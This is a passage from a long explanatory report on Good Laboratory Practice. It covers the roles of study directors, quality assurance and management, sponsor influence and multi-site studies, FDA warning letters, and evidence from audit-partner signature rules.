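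The OECD does not specify whether the new director answers for the whole report or only for the amendment. The narrower reading seems more natural because the new compliance statement concerns the changes, and the first director's signature would still cover the rest. The new director was not there on day 41 and can describe the fresh bottle only from the archived records.

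## What is left to quality assurance and to management?

The director of the preservative study answers for its conduct and conclusions, but management hires the technicians and quality assurance (QA) inspects her work.

Section 58.31 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2002) gives management seven duties for each study. Management appoints the director, replaces the director when needed, and supplies staff and equipment on schedule. It must make sure that the laboratory has a QA unit, that someone has tested the substance's identity and purity, and that staff understand their jobs. It must also make sure that the director hears of any departure from GLP that QA reports, and that someone corrects it and documents the correction. QA depends on this last duty because it cannot order a correction itself.

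Under section 58.35, QA monitors each study on management's behalf and must be "entirely separate from and independent of" the people who direct and carry out that study. FindLaw's copy had the same wording in January 2025. The OECD's guidance on QA, *Advisory Document of the Working Party on Good Laboratory Practice* (2022), also treats QA as a service to management. The table draws on this guidance and on the FDA's *Organization & Personnel*, which sets the American and OECD rules side by side.

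| Task | Study director | QA | Management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments | none | none | appoints the director and QA staff |
| Study plan | signs it | checks that it contains what GLP requires | makes sure the director has approved it |
| Staff and equipment | confirms they are in place before the start | can report a shortage | supplies them |
| SOPs | acknowledges departures from them | checks that staff follow them | approves them |
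| Critical phases | advises on which to inspect | chooses and inspects them | receives the results |
| Deviations | judges their effect and decides the correction | detects and reports them | makes sure the correction happens |
| Final report | writes and signs it | compares it with the raw data | receives QA's findings |
| Archive | makes sure the records get there | inspects it | appoints the archivist |

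### Keeping inspectors out of the study

The FDA explained in 1987 that it requires QA to be separate from the conduct of a study so that QA inspectors can speak candidly, without a real or apparent conflict of interest. If the QA inspector had also dosed the rats on day 41, he would have had to report his own mistake.

The separation applies study by study, so a toxicologist who works on one study can inspect another. The FDA allowed this because many small laboratories could not afford a permanent QA staff. Some commenters objected that people should not monitor studies similar to their own work. Their concern was reasonable, because two toxicologists who inspect each other's studies both have a reason to be lenient.

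The OECD adds that there must be no "hierarchical link, ascending or descending" between the inspector and the person they inspect. An auditor therefore cannot be the study director's subordinate, who might fear her, or her boss, who might share the blame for her mistakes. Someone from another department can audit part-time if they have no link to the study and report directly to management. These rules do not prevent two people of equal rank from doing each other favours.

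### Checking the plan and choosing what to inspect

QA's first contact with the director is usually over the study plan. The auditor looks for missing items and checks that the plan is clear and consistent. He can point out that the preservative plan does not say how often staff will weigh the rats, but it is not his job to decide whether 200 mg/kg is a sensible top dose. According to the FDA's *Questions and Answers* (1981), QA should not "second-guess" the scientific procedures. This partly answers the laboratories that feared in the 1970s that QA would interfere with the director's judgement.

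The auditor then chooses which critical phases to inspect, meaning the steps, such as dosing, that staff must perform correctly for the study to be valid. QA decides, but the OECD considers it essential to consult the director or another expert who knows the methods well. The director might tell the auditor that the laboratory has never mixed this preservative into oil before. The OECD would usually have him inspect a new step like that even if it is simple, but a complicated step that has gone well for years may need few inspections. The director cannot tell him to stay out of the dosing room. If she could, a director with something to hide could steer inspections away from it.

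Until 1987 the FDA required QA to inspect longer studies every three months. It now leaves the schedule to QA, but expects at least one inspection while each study is under way and inspections of every phase across a series of studies. The OECD also allows process-based inspections, in which an inspection of a routine procedure covers many studies. QA may therefore never observe the experimental work of a particular study, which some national authorities do not accept.

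An auditor who watches the dosing on day 18 will not see a technician pick up the wrong bottle on day 41. Inspections like these are much better at finding a bad routine than a single mistake.

### Findings and the director's answer

Suppose on day 18 the auditor sees a technician filling in the dosing sheets from memory at the end of a shift, although GLP requires staff to record data promptly. The auditor writes up what he saw and sends it to both the director and management, so neither can keep it from the other. If a finding might jeopardise the study's compliance, the OECD strongly recommends that he tell them immediately, before finishing the report.

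In the United States, QA must also send management and the study director periodic status reports on each study. The FDA proposed in 1984 to drop these as unnecessary when there was nothing unusual to report, but commenters persuaded it to keep them. One had warned that without the reports, managers who cared little about GLP could ignore QA's concerns.

The director must respond to the finding. She decides on the correction, proposes a schedule and assesses whether the problem affects the study's validity. In this case she might tell the technician to record each dose as it is given, and she might compare the earlier sheets with the amount of liquid left in the bottles. If she also wants another technician or a change to the SOP, she needs management's approval.

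Her answer goes back to the auditor, who checks that it covers everything he found and that her solution complies with GLP. If she proposed letting the technician fill in the sheets at lunchtime, he could object that the entries would still not be prompt. But the OECD says he should not make the correction himself, because he may later have to inspect it.

### What the QA statement attests

QA inspects every final report for which the laboratory claims GLP compliance. The OECD recommends doing this once the data are complete and the director has dealt with any comments from the sponsor. The auditor checks that the report describes the methods accurately and that its results match the raw data.

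The FDA said in 1979 that quality assurance (QA) should trace a random sample of the numbers rather than every one, because some long studies contain several hundred thousand observations. The agency did not expect QA to recheck the calculations, which the scientists would already have checked, and it set no acceptable error rate.

If a rat's weight is 312 grams in the report and 321 on the data sheet, the auditor tells the director, who has to find out which is right. The auditor must not alter the raw data. The OECD even discourages auditors from marking the sheets with a stamp or coloured pen to show they have checked them.

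QA then signs a statement, which goes into the final report. For the preservative study, it might read:

> QA inspected the study plan on 2 March, dosing on 2 April, the post-mortem examinations on 14 June, and the raw data and final report on 7 September. QA reported the results to the study director and management the day after each inspection. The final report accurately and completely reflects the raw data.

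The American rules require the QA statement in the final report to give only the dates of the inspections and the dates on which QA reported its findings. The FDA proposed adding the phases inspected and the number of inspections, but dropped the idea after 11 comments opposed it, mostly because of the extra paperwork. It agreed that it could get the information from other records. The OECD requires the statement to give the types of inspection and the phases inspected, and to confirm that the report reflects the raw data. UK GLPMA (2022), guidance from Britain's GLP monitoring authority, says the statement's purpose is to provide evidence of enough relevant monitoring to assure the study's compliance.

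The example does not include the auditor's findings. A laboratory could issue the same statement for a study with no problems and for one with several serious problems that the director had corrected.

By signing the statement, the auditor confirms that the report gives the pathologist's liver findings correctly, but does not endorse the science. The auditor has not confirmed that the pathologist was right or that 100 mg/kg is harmless, and could still sign if the director chose an unsuitable statistical test and reported its result accurately.

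The OECD's version of the QA statement comes closer to a second signature on compliance. The OECD expects laboratories to have procedures ensuring that the statement reflects QA's acceptance of the study director's own compliance statement, and it recommends that QA sign only if her claim can be supported. An American auditor who thought the director had left something out could, in principle, still sign a truthful list of dates.

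### Decisions that QA cannot make

QA does not approve deviations. The American rule requires it to determine that nobody departed from the protocol or an SOP "without proper authorization and documentation". When one commenter complained that this seemed to require QA's approval in advance, the FDA replied that QA has to detect deviations, not authorise them. After the double dose on day 41, the auditor can check that the director explained and dated the technician's note and that she signed Amendment 1 before the extra checks began, but he cannot decide whether the double dose matters.

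Some other quality systems do give QA this power, and the OECD warns laboratories that use several systems not to confuse them. An auditor who had approved the handling of the double dose would find it awkward to criticise that decision when he inspected the final report.

Management decides whether a study has enough staff and equipment, even though it also has to pay for any extra technicians. QA can use the master schedule to see whether the laboratory has taken on too much work, and can tell management that two technicians cannot dose 80 rats on time, but management decides what to do about it. The FDA provides some check on this by having inspectors look at how management controls study directors' workloads, whether it supports QA, and whether anyone acts on the problems QA reports.

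### Which jobs one person can hold

The same person cannot direct a study and inspect it, and managers cannot do QA work. QA must report to someone senior enough to get problems corrected. The FDA allows QA to report to the manager in charge of drug safety testing, for example, as long as that manager is not directing the study being inspected.

Whether a manager can direct a study is less straightforward. In 1993 Dull sent EPA inspectors Advisory No. 59, a reply to the head of a company that was about to conduct field studies for an industry task force. This person controlled the company's finances and technical work and wanted to be the study director. The company's QA officer would report both to the director and to a representative of the task force or one of its member companies, who would act as management.

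The EPA replied that this would not fully comply with GLP. The director would still employ the QA officer, even if an outsider had the title of management. The FDA bars chief executives from directing studies for the same reason. It was also unclear who would make sure that the director corrected the problems QA found.

The EPA did not tell the head of the company to give up the idea. It asked for three changes:

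- QA had to come from outside the company.
- Someone above the company had to have the power to appoint and replace the study director and to choose QA.
- Written procedures had to show who was responsible for each duty.

The director could then keep some management duties, such as making sure staff and equipment are available. This seems sensible for a small company whose most experienced scientist is also its head, as long as the director cannot dismiss the auditor or block their own replacement.

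The letter also corrected the applicant's claim that the director would "approve" the protocol. Under the EPA's rules, the sponsor approves the protocol and the director signs it, whereas under the OECD Principles the director approves it by signing and dating it.

The OECD has no general rule on combining the other roles, such as study director and manager, or study director and archivist. In its FAQ, it advises considering the person's workload and possible conflicts of interest in each case, and probably discussing the case with the national monitoring authority. QA staff can take on extra work such as managing SOPs or calibrating equipment, but someone else must inspect that work.

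### When the director and QA disagree

Suppose the system that monitors the temperature in the rats' room runs out of storage and overwrites 29 hours of records. The director wants to treat this as a deviation from an SOP, because the rats stayed healthy. The auditor thinks the compliance statement must list the loss as an exception, because GLP required the laboratory to keep those raw data. Stanley-Fazio (2026) classifies a similar case as the auditor does in *Exceptions vs Deviations*, a set of training slides on the EPA's rules.

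The auditor cannot add the exception to the director's statement, but he can take the matter to management and, under the OECD's guidance, refuse to sign the QA statement until she has resolved it. In Britain, this would stop her from claiming compliance, because the UK GLPMA says her compliance statement is valid only if the QA statement is already in place. Elsewhere, a regulator might reject a study with an incomplete QA statement. The director can easily resolve the matter by stating that the study complied except for the 29 hours of missing records.

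If the study director refuses, management has to step in, because the American rules require it to make sure that the departures from GLP that QA reports are corrected. Management can press her to answer the auditor and, as a last resort, replace her. Nothing in the rules lets a manager sign the report for her, so management would have to find a new director willing to sign. The change of director would appear in the master schedule and the protocol.

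Management could also side with the director. It cannot sign the QA statement itself, but it appoints the QA staff and might assign a more agreeable auditor to the study. This is the main weakness of the arrangement, and an AI developer's internal reviewers could have the same problem. GLP makes QA independent of the study director, but not of the company. The OECD suggests that a laboratory's QA procedures cover disagreements, but it does not say whose view should prevail.

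The auditor has much less influence over a scientific dispute. Suppose the pathologist had reported slight liver changes in two rats in group 3, and the director had put them down to normal variation. The auditor might think she was wrong, but the interpretation is hers to make. If she left the two rats out of the report, however, he could object that it did not completely reflect the raw data. QA can therefore insist that readers see the evidence against the director's conclusion, even though it cannot make her change it.

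A regulator may never learn that they disagreed. The final report contains the QA statement, with its dates, and lists the exception only if the director agreed to include it. Under section 58.35, FDA inspectors can see when each inspection happened, which study and phase it covered, and who carried it out, so they could notice a change of auditor but not the reason for it. The FDA said in 1979 that its inspectors do not routinely read QA's audit reports, and that it would seek access through the courts if the contents became part of a lawsuit. But it can ask management to certify that QA is carrying out its inspections and following them up.

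The OECD is less strict about inspectors reading the reports. Some national authorities occasionally read them to check that QA is working, or that management acted on a serious problem. The OECD says authorities should never use the reports as an easy way to find a laboratory's faults. Presumably auditors would write less frankly if they expected a regulator to read every criticism. An article in BioPharm International (2021) objected to an FDA proposal to inspect all QA records "when necessary", arguing that it would harm the relationship between QA, management and study directors.

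I find the argument about frankness plausible, but the secrecy could hide a disagreement from the regulator. If the auditor gave in over the missing temperature records, the report would look as though he and the director had always agreed. Letters and emails might show otherwise. Stanley-Fazio emphasises keeping the correspondence when a sponsor and a director disagree about a compliance statement, and expects QA to be part of the discussion. The auditor's own file might be harder to find, because the OECD allows a laboratory to archive it separately from the rest of the study so that it does not later pass to the sponsor.

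## How does one person stay in control when sponsors and several sites are involved?

So far the preservative study has taken place in one building, with a sponsor who leaves the director alone. In many studies another company does part of the work at its own site, where the director cannot look in on it. The sponsor, who is paying for the study, may also have views about the conclusions.

### Work at another site

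Suppose the manufacturer wants to know how much of the preservative reaches the rats' blood. The laboratory cannot measure this, so it sends frozen plasma, the liquid part of the blood, to a second laboratory. The study director cannot supervise the chemists at the second laboratory, so a principal investigator, a suitably trained and experienced person there, runs that phase on her behalf.

The study plan identifies the principal investigator and defines the role. He makes sure that his phase follows the plan, the relevant SOPs and GLP. If a freezer fails overnight, he can move the plasma samples and write up the deviation himself. The OECD also expects him to contact the study director about anything that may affect the study's objectives, which would probably include samples that have thawed.

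Under the OECD's rules, the study director cannot delegate approval of the study plan, its amendments or the final report, or responsibility for making sure that the whole study follows GLP. If the principal investigator wants to switch to another method of analysis, he therefore has to ask the director for an amendment, even though he knows far more chemistry than she does. This takes time, but it is useful because he may not know what the rest of the study requires of his results.

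The OECD concedes that "responsibility for the overall conduct of the study" may have to be read broadly when the study director is far from the work. She has to rely on the principal investigator for what happens at his site, so the OECD wants written lines of authority and a record of all their communications. The FDA quotes the OECD's 2002 guidance on multi-site studies, which says that clear responsibilities and good communication can prevent many of the problems in such studies.

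The OECD's *Position Paper Regarding Possible Influence of Sponsors on Conclusions of GLP Studies* (2020) accepts studies in which the director's own laboratory does no experiments and contractors, perhaps in other countries, carry out every phase under principal investigators. The director's laboratory must still have systems that comply with GLP, and its national authority can inspect it. The laboratory should also hold either the final report of each phase or all the raw data.

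Allowing either seems too generous, because a director who has only the phase reports cannot compare them with the original measurements. She is then close to being the mere coordinator the FDA rejected in 1987, except that she approves every amendment and signs for the whole study.

Sometimes a sponsor says that a phase is too difficult for any GLP laboratory and wants to do it in its own non-GLP laboratory. In some countries, the national authority must approve this first. The director must then list the site as an exception in her compliance statement.

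### How specialists' reports reach the final report

The final report includes the principal investigator's signed report on the plasma and the pathologist's signed report. The OECD expects the director to keep up with their findings during the study and to evaluate each report before she includes it.

This evaluation matters most when the reports do not fit together. For example, the chemist might find preservative in the plasma of group 1, which was meant to receive only corn oil. Even if he measured it correctly, he may not know whether someone gave the rats the wrong bottle or mislabelled the tubes. The director has the dosing records and can investigate.

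The study director can also reach a different conclusion from a specialist's, and readers can compare the two because the specialist's signed report is included. But they may not see an earlier version that the specialist changed after talking with the director or the sponsor. In 2016 the FDA proposed that the final report include both the original and any amended version of each scientist's signed report, because omitting the original could introduce bias, intentionally or not. BIO objected that collecting signatures from everyone involved would be a heavy burden with little benefit. The FDA's proposal would reveal changes to a signed report, but not to an unsigned draft.

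### Pressure from the sponsor

The experts who revised the OECD Principles in the 1990s could not agree on whether or how to cover the sponsor's role, so the OECD dealt with it in a separate advisory document. *The Role and Responsibilities of the Sponsor* (1998) gives the study director ultimate responsibility for a study's scientific validity and leaves the sponsor to decide whether to submit the product for registration. It also tells sponsors not to rely solely on a laboratory's assurances about GLP, and suggests that they monitor the laboratory before and during the study. Sponsors therefore have good reason to be in frequent contact with the laboratory, and a less conscientious sponsor could use that contact to influence the results.

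Officials from ten countries drafted the 2020 position paper to strengthen study directors' independence. The paper starts from "a perception" that sponsors may influence studies, but it gives no cases or figures, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The OECD worries that a sponsor could put pressure on a contract laboratory, and that a laboratory could neglect the integrity of its data to please a customer. The second problem is harder to detect because the sponsor may have written nothing improper.

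The paper strongly recommends that the study director and the sponsor's representative be different people. Otherwise the person who signs for the results might also be responsible for getting the product approved.

The sponsor and a test site must also not discuss a study without the director, even if the sponsor chose the site or owns it. Suppose the manufacturer's toxicologist calls the chemist and asks him to repeat three plasma measurements that look too high. The chemist now has instructions from two people, and the director may receive the new figures without knowing about the old ones.

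The paper covers many other situations, including these:

| What the sponsor does | What the OECD expects |
|---|---|
| Comments on the draft report | The laboratory keeps the relevant correspondence, the drafts or both. QA audits the report after the director has dealt with the comments. |
| Delays its comments | The study plan or contract sets a deadline, after which the director issues the report without them. |
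| Lends staff to the study | They work under the laboratory's control and report deviations to the director. The study plan says who supplied them. |
| Provides the QA inspectors | The study plan justifies this, and the laboratory's management formally appoints them. |
| Withholds data on the substance under test | The final report says so, if the laboratory has not analysed the substance itself. |
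| Stops the study, or asks for it to lose its GLP status | The laboratory keeps the sponsor's reasons and marks the change on the master schedule. |
| Wants to reopen a finished report to reanalyse the data | The authorities usually refuse, though they may agree in exceptional cases, such as a request from a regulator. |

Most of these measures leave the sponsor free to make its case but create a record of what it said. Suppose the draft report on the preservative describes slight liver changes in two rats in group 3 as "possibly related to treatment", and the manufacturer asks the director to call them normal variation. The manufacturer may be right, since it may have seen the same changes in untreated rats in earlier studies. If she agrees, an inspector can later find the request in the file and ask her why. But a regulator who reads only the final report will not know about the request,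 and if the manufacturer made it by telephone, there may be no record of it. The QA audit would not settle whether the new wording was justified, because it does not cover interpretation.

The position paper is stricter about the slides. The sponsor sometimes arranges the peer review, in which a second pathologist re-examines some of them. The OECD says this may be justifiable because the sponsor knows the substance well, but it expects the laboratory to keep all correspondence about the evaluation of those slides. An inspector could then read a sponsor's letter arguing for a different diagnosis, even if the pathologist's early notes, which the FDA does not count as raw data, were gone.

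### When the sponsor owns the laboratory

If a manufacturer sponsors a study in its own GLP laboratory, the sponsor's representative and the laboratory's management can be the same person. The OECD accepts this and says that the sponsor organisation then has "full responsibility for the conduct of studies". The study director still answers for each study, so the phrase presumably means that no outside contractor shares the responsibility.

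In the preservative study, this person would appoint the director, decide how many technicians she gets and choose the QA staff, but would also want the preservative on the market. The rule that the director must not be the sponsor's representative gives her limited protection if the representative is her boss.

The OECD asks such companies to define each role clearly, to be open about how they make decisions on a study, and to keep the documents and correspondence needed to verify its conduct. Keeping those records is harder within one company, because an in-house director might hear the manufacturer's comments on a draft over lunch, while a contract laboratory would probably receive them by email. When the head of a small company wanted to direct his own field studies, the EPA required that someone above the company be able to replace him. The OECD does not ask these companies for a comparable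 outsider.

Contract laboratories are not necessarily more independent, because people there may worry about losing a customer, much as an in-house director may worry about her career. The position paper offers no evidence on which pressure distorts more studies.

### One programme, several directors

A sponsor can also avoid having a single director by splitting the work into separate studies, each with its own director, plan and conclusion. In the OECD's example, dosing the animals is one study, analysing their plasma is a second, and calculating how the substance moves through the body is a third.

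In the preservative study, suppose staff had taken blood from group 3 on day 41, a few hours after the technician mistakenly gave those rats a double dose. If the amount in the blood rises in proportion to the dose, the plasma would contain about twice as much preservative as usual. The second director would measure it accurately, but unless the third director knew about the mistake, she would take the result as the normal level for rats on 100 mg/kg a day, the dose that caused no liver damage. A regulator comparing this level with the amount expected in people's blood would think the margin of safety was about twice as wide as it was.

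All three directors could sign honest reports. The first would have described the double dose in hers, and the OECD requires the plans and reports of such studies to refer clearly to one another, so a careful third director could look up the dosing results and find the mistake. But she might do her calculations before the first report was finished, and nobody would be specifically responsible for telling her about the double dose. If the three parts had been phases of one study, the director who took the phone call on day 41 would also have signed for the calculation.

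Only the sponsor answers for the whole package. Both OECD documents on sponsors make it responsible for "the integrity of the assembled package of unaltered final reports". The sponsor clearly must not alter a report, but this wording is less clear about whether it must notice when two accurate reports do not fit together. As the product's manufacturer, it also has little incentive to look for an error that makes the product seem safer.

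The OECD tolerates the practice but warns that some regulators may not accept a safety study in this form. Around 1990 the EPA refused to let pesticide companies split field and laboratory work in much the same way. The EPA's position seems better wherever one part of the work depends on details of another, as the blood calculation does. Separate directors would do less harm if, say, one study tested skin irritation and another tested toxicity to fish, because neither would depend on the other's data.

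### The FDA's proposal of 2016

Most of the FDA's current GLP rules date from before multi-site studies became common. They define the testing facility as the place that gives the substance to the animals, which does not suit a study whose director works elsewhere. When the agency asked for ideas in December 2010, it received about 90 comments, many from commenters who wanted clearer responsibilities in multi-site studies.

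In August 2016 the FDA proposed defining the testing facility as whoever is responsible for conducting, coordinating or completing the study. The testing facility would appoint the study director, who would remain the single point of control. The rules would state for the first time that she cannot delegate overall responsibility, but she could appoint principal investigators, even for a study at one site, such as a large campus with several buildings.

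The proposal also called for a "GLP Quality System", a set of written procedures and responsibilities covering all of a laboratory's studies. Senior managers would have to maintain and review it. The FDA said it could inspect only a limited number of studies, so it relied on sponsors and managers to help ensure reliable data. It estimated the cost at about $52 million a year and said it lacked the information to quantify the benefits.

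Sponsors would have had new duties to make sure that the protocol met the rules, document that contractors were qualified, set up lines of communication among everyone involved, and approve each protocol amendment before it took effect.

BIO objected that the proposal spread control across managers, the sponsor, contributing scientists, principal investigators and QA, and would leave people unsure who was ultimately accountable. For instance, both the sponsor and the study director would have had to ensure good communication. The FDA had said that some overlap was deliberate, because the roles act as checks on one another.

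BIO's complaint is too broad. A sponsor can check whether a protocol meets the rules without giving orders to the technicians, just as QA can inspect a study without taking control of it. But BIO was right about communication, because each party could blame the other if a message was lost.

BIO also made a strong case against requiring the sponsor's signature on amendments, warning that waiting for it could delay changes that were scientifically necessary or that protected the animals. Under the proposal, the director of the preservative study would have needed the manufacturer's signature on Amendment 1 before the extra checks on the rats could begin. This would in effect have let the sponsor veto changes mid-study, although the OECD was soon to publish a paper on limiting sponsors' influence.

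Drug companies raised other objections. Bristol-Myers Squibb called the proposal "administratively and operationally burdensome" (Brennan, 2017, *Pharma Companies Take Issue With FDA Proposal to Overhaul Nonclinical Study Regulations*). Pfizer welcomed the quality system but disliked parts of the QA section and wanted closer agreement with the OECD.

The FDA has not made the proposal final. Its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), listed a replacement in its *Regulatory Agenda* (2025). The FDA planned to propose the new rule, which would again require a modern quality system, in August 2026 and withdraw the 2016 version at the same time. Craven (2026) reported in *This Week at FDA* on 14 August 2026 that the department's latest agenda still listed the new rule as a proposal, so the 2016 version was apparently still pending ten years after it was published.

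The 2025 agenda does not mention sponsors or study directors, so it is unclear whether the FDA will try again to give sponsors a say over amendments. Under the existing rules, a sponsor approves the protocol at the start and must tell any contractor that the work has to follow GLP, but has few other explicit duties.

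## Does naming one responsible person make results more reliable?

Nobody seems to have run an experiment comparing the number of errors in laboratory studies with and without a study director. GLP requires every study to have a director, so most of the evidence from GLP comes from inspectors' reports on directors who failed. Auditing offers better evidence, because some countries only required accounting firms to name the partner in charge of an audit long after most of the other rules had taken effect.

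### What FDA inspectors find

*Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies; Proposed Rule* (2016), the FDA's estimate of the costs and benefits of its planned revision, reports the results of 309 GLP inspections that the agency classified between 2007 and 2012. Depending on the year, 2 to 12 percent found violations serious enough for official action. Problems with organisation and personnel accounted for 302 of the 777 citations between 2006 and 2012, more than any other category. But this category combines failures by study directors, QA and management, so it doesn't show how often the director was at fault.

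In fiscal year 2024, the FDA carried out 37 GLP inspections and issued written observations after 17. It grouped the problems into four themes, one of which was the study director. Some directors had not made sure that staff recorded and verified all the data, and some had left deviations out of the final report.

The FDA does not pick laboratories at random, so these figures are not an error rate for GLP studies in general. The FDA said in 1981 that it visits some laboratories routinely and others because of questionable data or a tip.

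### Three warning letters

The FDA's warning letters show more clearly how directors fail. At Mid-Link Testing in Tianjin, China, several animals in one study were recorded as gaining exactly 0.5 grams between weighings. One of the laboratory's study directors told inspectors that when technicians could not get a stable reading, they took the previous day's weight and added a number. According to the FDA's *Mid-Link Testing Company, Ltd* (2024), the study director did not notice that the weights were improbable, and they went into the final report. The agency cited duties (b) and (c) of section 58.33, on accurate data and unforeseen circumstances.

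The FDA's *Samm Solutions, Inc., d.b.a. BTS Research* (2023) concerns a laboratory in San Diego. Staff skipped some of the blood tests a protocol required on day 28 because the only chemicals they had were out of date. A machine that measures clotting also failed, and the technician did not tell the study director because he planned to run the samples again. When staff tried two months later, there was not enough blood left. The FDA found no record that the director had noted any of this when it happened. It also cited duty (f) because records were missing from the archive, as they had been at the FDA's previous inspection in 2019. The laboratory explained that one director had worked remotely for most of his time in the role and had relied on a coordinator who had since left.

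According to records at Jiangsu Kerbio, in Changzhou, China, one employee shaved three rabbits for one study and weighed three for another at exactly 17:19. An inspector watched someone fill in records going back 26 days for an ongoing study. In 12 finished studies, the study director had changed the product's details or photograph in the final report because the sponsor asked. The FDA cited duties (a), (b) and (e) in *Jiangsu Kerbio Medical Technology Group Co* (2025). The FDA (2025) also listed a failure by the study director first in a letter that June to another testing company, CCIC Huatongwei.

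Sole responsibility clearly did not make these directors look at the data. A second signature did not help much either. At Jiangsu Kerbio, QA staff signed the reports of 63 studies to attest that the protocol, raw data and report had been audited, but the laboratory had records of a raw-data audit for only three.

The letters still don't show that the role is useless, because the FDA sends them only to laboratories with serious violations. They leave out cases where a director spotted invented weights in time.

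### Who pays for a failure

The FDA addressed each of the three letters to the head of the company. It told BTS Research that the testing facility was responsible for ensuring its studies followed the regulations. In both Chinese cases it noted that the violations involved various study directors over many months, and took this as a sign of systemic failure. That seems a fair reading, but it means the regulator used the director's role mainly to describe what had gone wrong in the laboratory, and took little action against the directors themselves.

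The formal penalties work the same way. Under sections 58.200 to 58.219 of the GLP regulations, the FDA can disqualify a testing facility if it broke the rules, this damaged the validity of its studies, and lesser measures such as warnings would probably not be enough. The agency can then disregard the facility's studies when it assesses products. It has no equivalent power over a study director, although it can disqualify individual doctors who run clinical trials. The 2016 proposal would have let the FDA inspect and disqualify anyone who conducts a phase of a study.

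A bad study can also harm the laboratory's customers. In 2025 the FDA announced that it would reject all study data from Mid-Link until the laboratory had dealt with the problems. Companies that had paid for those tests would have to repeat them elsewhere.

Individuals face prosecution only for something worse than carelessness, such as fraud or knowingly false statements. In April 2013, an Edinburgh court sentenced Steven Eaton to three months in prison under Britain's GLP regulations for selectively reporting data on an experimental cancer drug while working for Aptuit, a contract laboratory. He was the first person imprisoned under those regulations, which had been in force since 1999. A director who signs a report without noticing that the weights are impossible may lose her job, but she is unlikely to be prosecuted if she believed the report was true.

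### What GLP cannot show

Even a large improvement in laboratory studies after 1979 would not show that study directors caused it. The same rules also introduced QA, archives, written procedures and regular inspections, any of which could have discouraged fraud. The FDA could not quantify the benefits of its whole 2016 revision, and isolating the effect of one role would be even harder.

The answer also depends on what "reliable" means. John Peterson Myers, Frederick vom Saal and colleagues raised this issue in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices as a Criterion for Selecting Data* (2009), using the example of bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics and can linings that can mimic the hormone oestrogen. They objected that American and European regulators relied on a few industry-funded GLP studies, which had found no harm at low doses, and gave little weight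 to many academic studies that had found harm.

The critics mainly targeted a mouse study by the toxicologist Rochelle Tyl and colleagues. They thought the untreated males had suspiciously heavy prostates, perhaps because of poor dissection or disease. Tyl's team had given some mice oestrogen to confirm that they would respond to it, but the critics argued that the mice needed such a high dose to respond that the study could not have detected a weak effect.

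Tyl replied in the same journal that studies following official guidelines use more animals, more doses and a realistic route of exposure, while much of the academic work used small groups or injected the chemical. Richard Becker and colleagues, writing for industry associations, defended GLP as a way to give regulators records they can check, records that journal reviewers seldom see.

The replies are good arguments for keeping records and for large studies, but GLP still doesn't test whether the mice were sensitive enough. A study director could have signed a complete and accurate report whether or not they were. If naming one person helps at all in GLP, it is more likely to make the report match what happened in the laboratory than to improve the choice of experiment.

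### Partners who sign the audit

When an accounting firm audits a company, it puts one partner in charge. This engagement partner resembles a study director in that a team does most of the work, the client pays, and outsiders rely on the signed report. British and American partners traditionally signed only the firm's name. When regulators began to require the partner's own name, auditing standards and firms' internal checks stayed largely the same, so researchers could look for the effect of the name alone.

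Britain introduced the requirement for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared British companies' accounts from the first year of the rule with those from before it, and then with accounts from similar companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe.

Nobody can observe audit quality directly, so the researchers used several indirect measures, mainly abnormal accruals. Accruals are the part of a company's profit that comes from accounting estimates and timing instead of cash, such as a guess at how many customers will fail to pay. If accruals are much larger or smaller than a statistical model predicts, managers may be manipulating the profit and the auditor may be letting them.

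In Britain, abnormal accruals fell after the rule. Compared with a control group, they fell by 4.1 percent of a company's total assets in a sample of 2,104 observations. This is a big effect, since abnormal accruals averaged only about 10 percent of assets in a later American sample. Fewer companies met an earnings threshold, and meeting one can be a sign that managers adjusted figures to reach it. Auditors also issued more qualified reports, which state reservations about the accounts, and charged more.

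By contrast, Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014) found no substantial change in audit quality after the Netherlands introduced a similar rule. Their study, *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*, compared the years before and after the rule and used Britain as a second comparison.

### A name on a separate form

The American audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), suggested in 2009 that partners sign their audit reports. Accounting firms objected that partners already cared about their reputations and that a signature would expose them to lawsuits. After six years of argument, the board adopted a weaker rule. Since 31 January 2017, firms have had to name the partner on a separate document, Form AP, which they can file up to 35 days after the audit report first appears in a company's official filings.

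Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) studied the first five months in *What's in a Name?*, using methods similar to those of the British study, which Chan Li also co-wrote. Their simplest comparison was between a company's last audit before the rule and its first one after it. For accruals, this comparison covered 3,185 companies.

They also needed control groups to estimate what would have happened without the rule. One consisted of large companies that had already identified the partner at their annual shareholders' meeting and put the recording or transcript online. Another consisted of companies whose auditors had signed their audit reports in the seven months before the rule began. If naming the partner mattered, audits should have improved more at companies whose partners the rule identified for the first time.

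| Comparison | Abnormal accruals, as a share of assets | Audit fees |
|---|---|---|
| Same companies, one year earlier | 0.5 points lower | about 4% higher |
| Against companies that had already named the partner | 0.3 points lower, not statistically significant | about 4% higher |
| Against companies audited just before the rule | no difference | no significant difference |

In the first row, the rule seems to have worked a little. *Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) reported a significant increase in audit quality in the rule's first year, and an earlier version of the study relied on before-and-after comparisons like this one. But comparisons with the two control groups show no statistically significant effect on accruals, so the improvement in the first row may have had other causes. A comparison of toxicology studies from before and after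 1979 would have the same problem, and it would be harder to detect because there would be no control group.

Small samples can hide a real effect, so Cunningham and colleagues also checked how large an effect their data could have missed. Compared with companies that had already named the partner, the plausible range for the change in accruals ran from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 1.4. The British fall of 4.1 points is well outside that range. Of their nine measures of quality, only the speed with which companies recognised bad news in their profits clearly improved. They could not use the best measure, later corrections to the accounts, because on average more than two years pass between the start of an error and its announcement.

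### Why Britain and America differ

The most obvious difference is that a British partner signs the report itself, while an American partner's name goes on a form that many readers of the accounts will never open. Steven Harris, a PCAOB board member, had wanted partners to sign the report because he thought signing would strengthen their sense of responsibility. He accepted the form as a compromise.

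The board also chose Form AP partly to limit the partner's personal risk. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rules* (2016), a partner's name in the audit report could have become part of the documents a company files when it sells shares, and the partner might have been personally liable for errors in them. A name on Form AP should not have this effect. The SEC approved the rule after finding that the board had taken reasonable steps to address liability.

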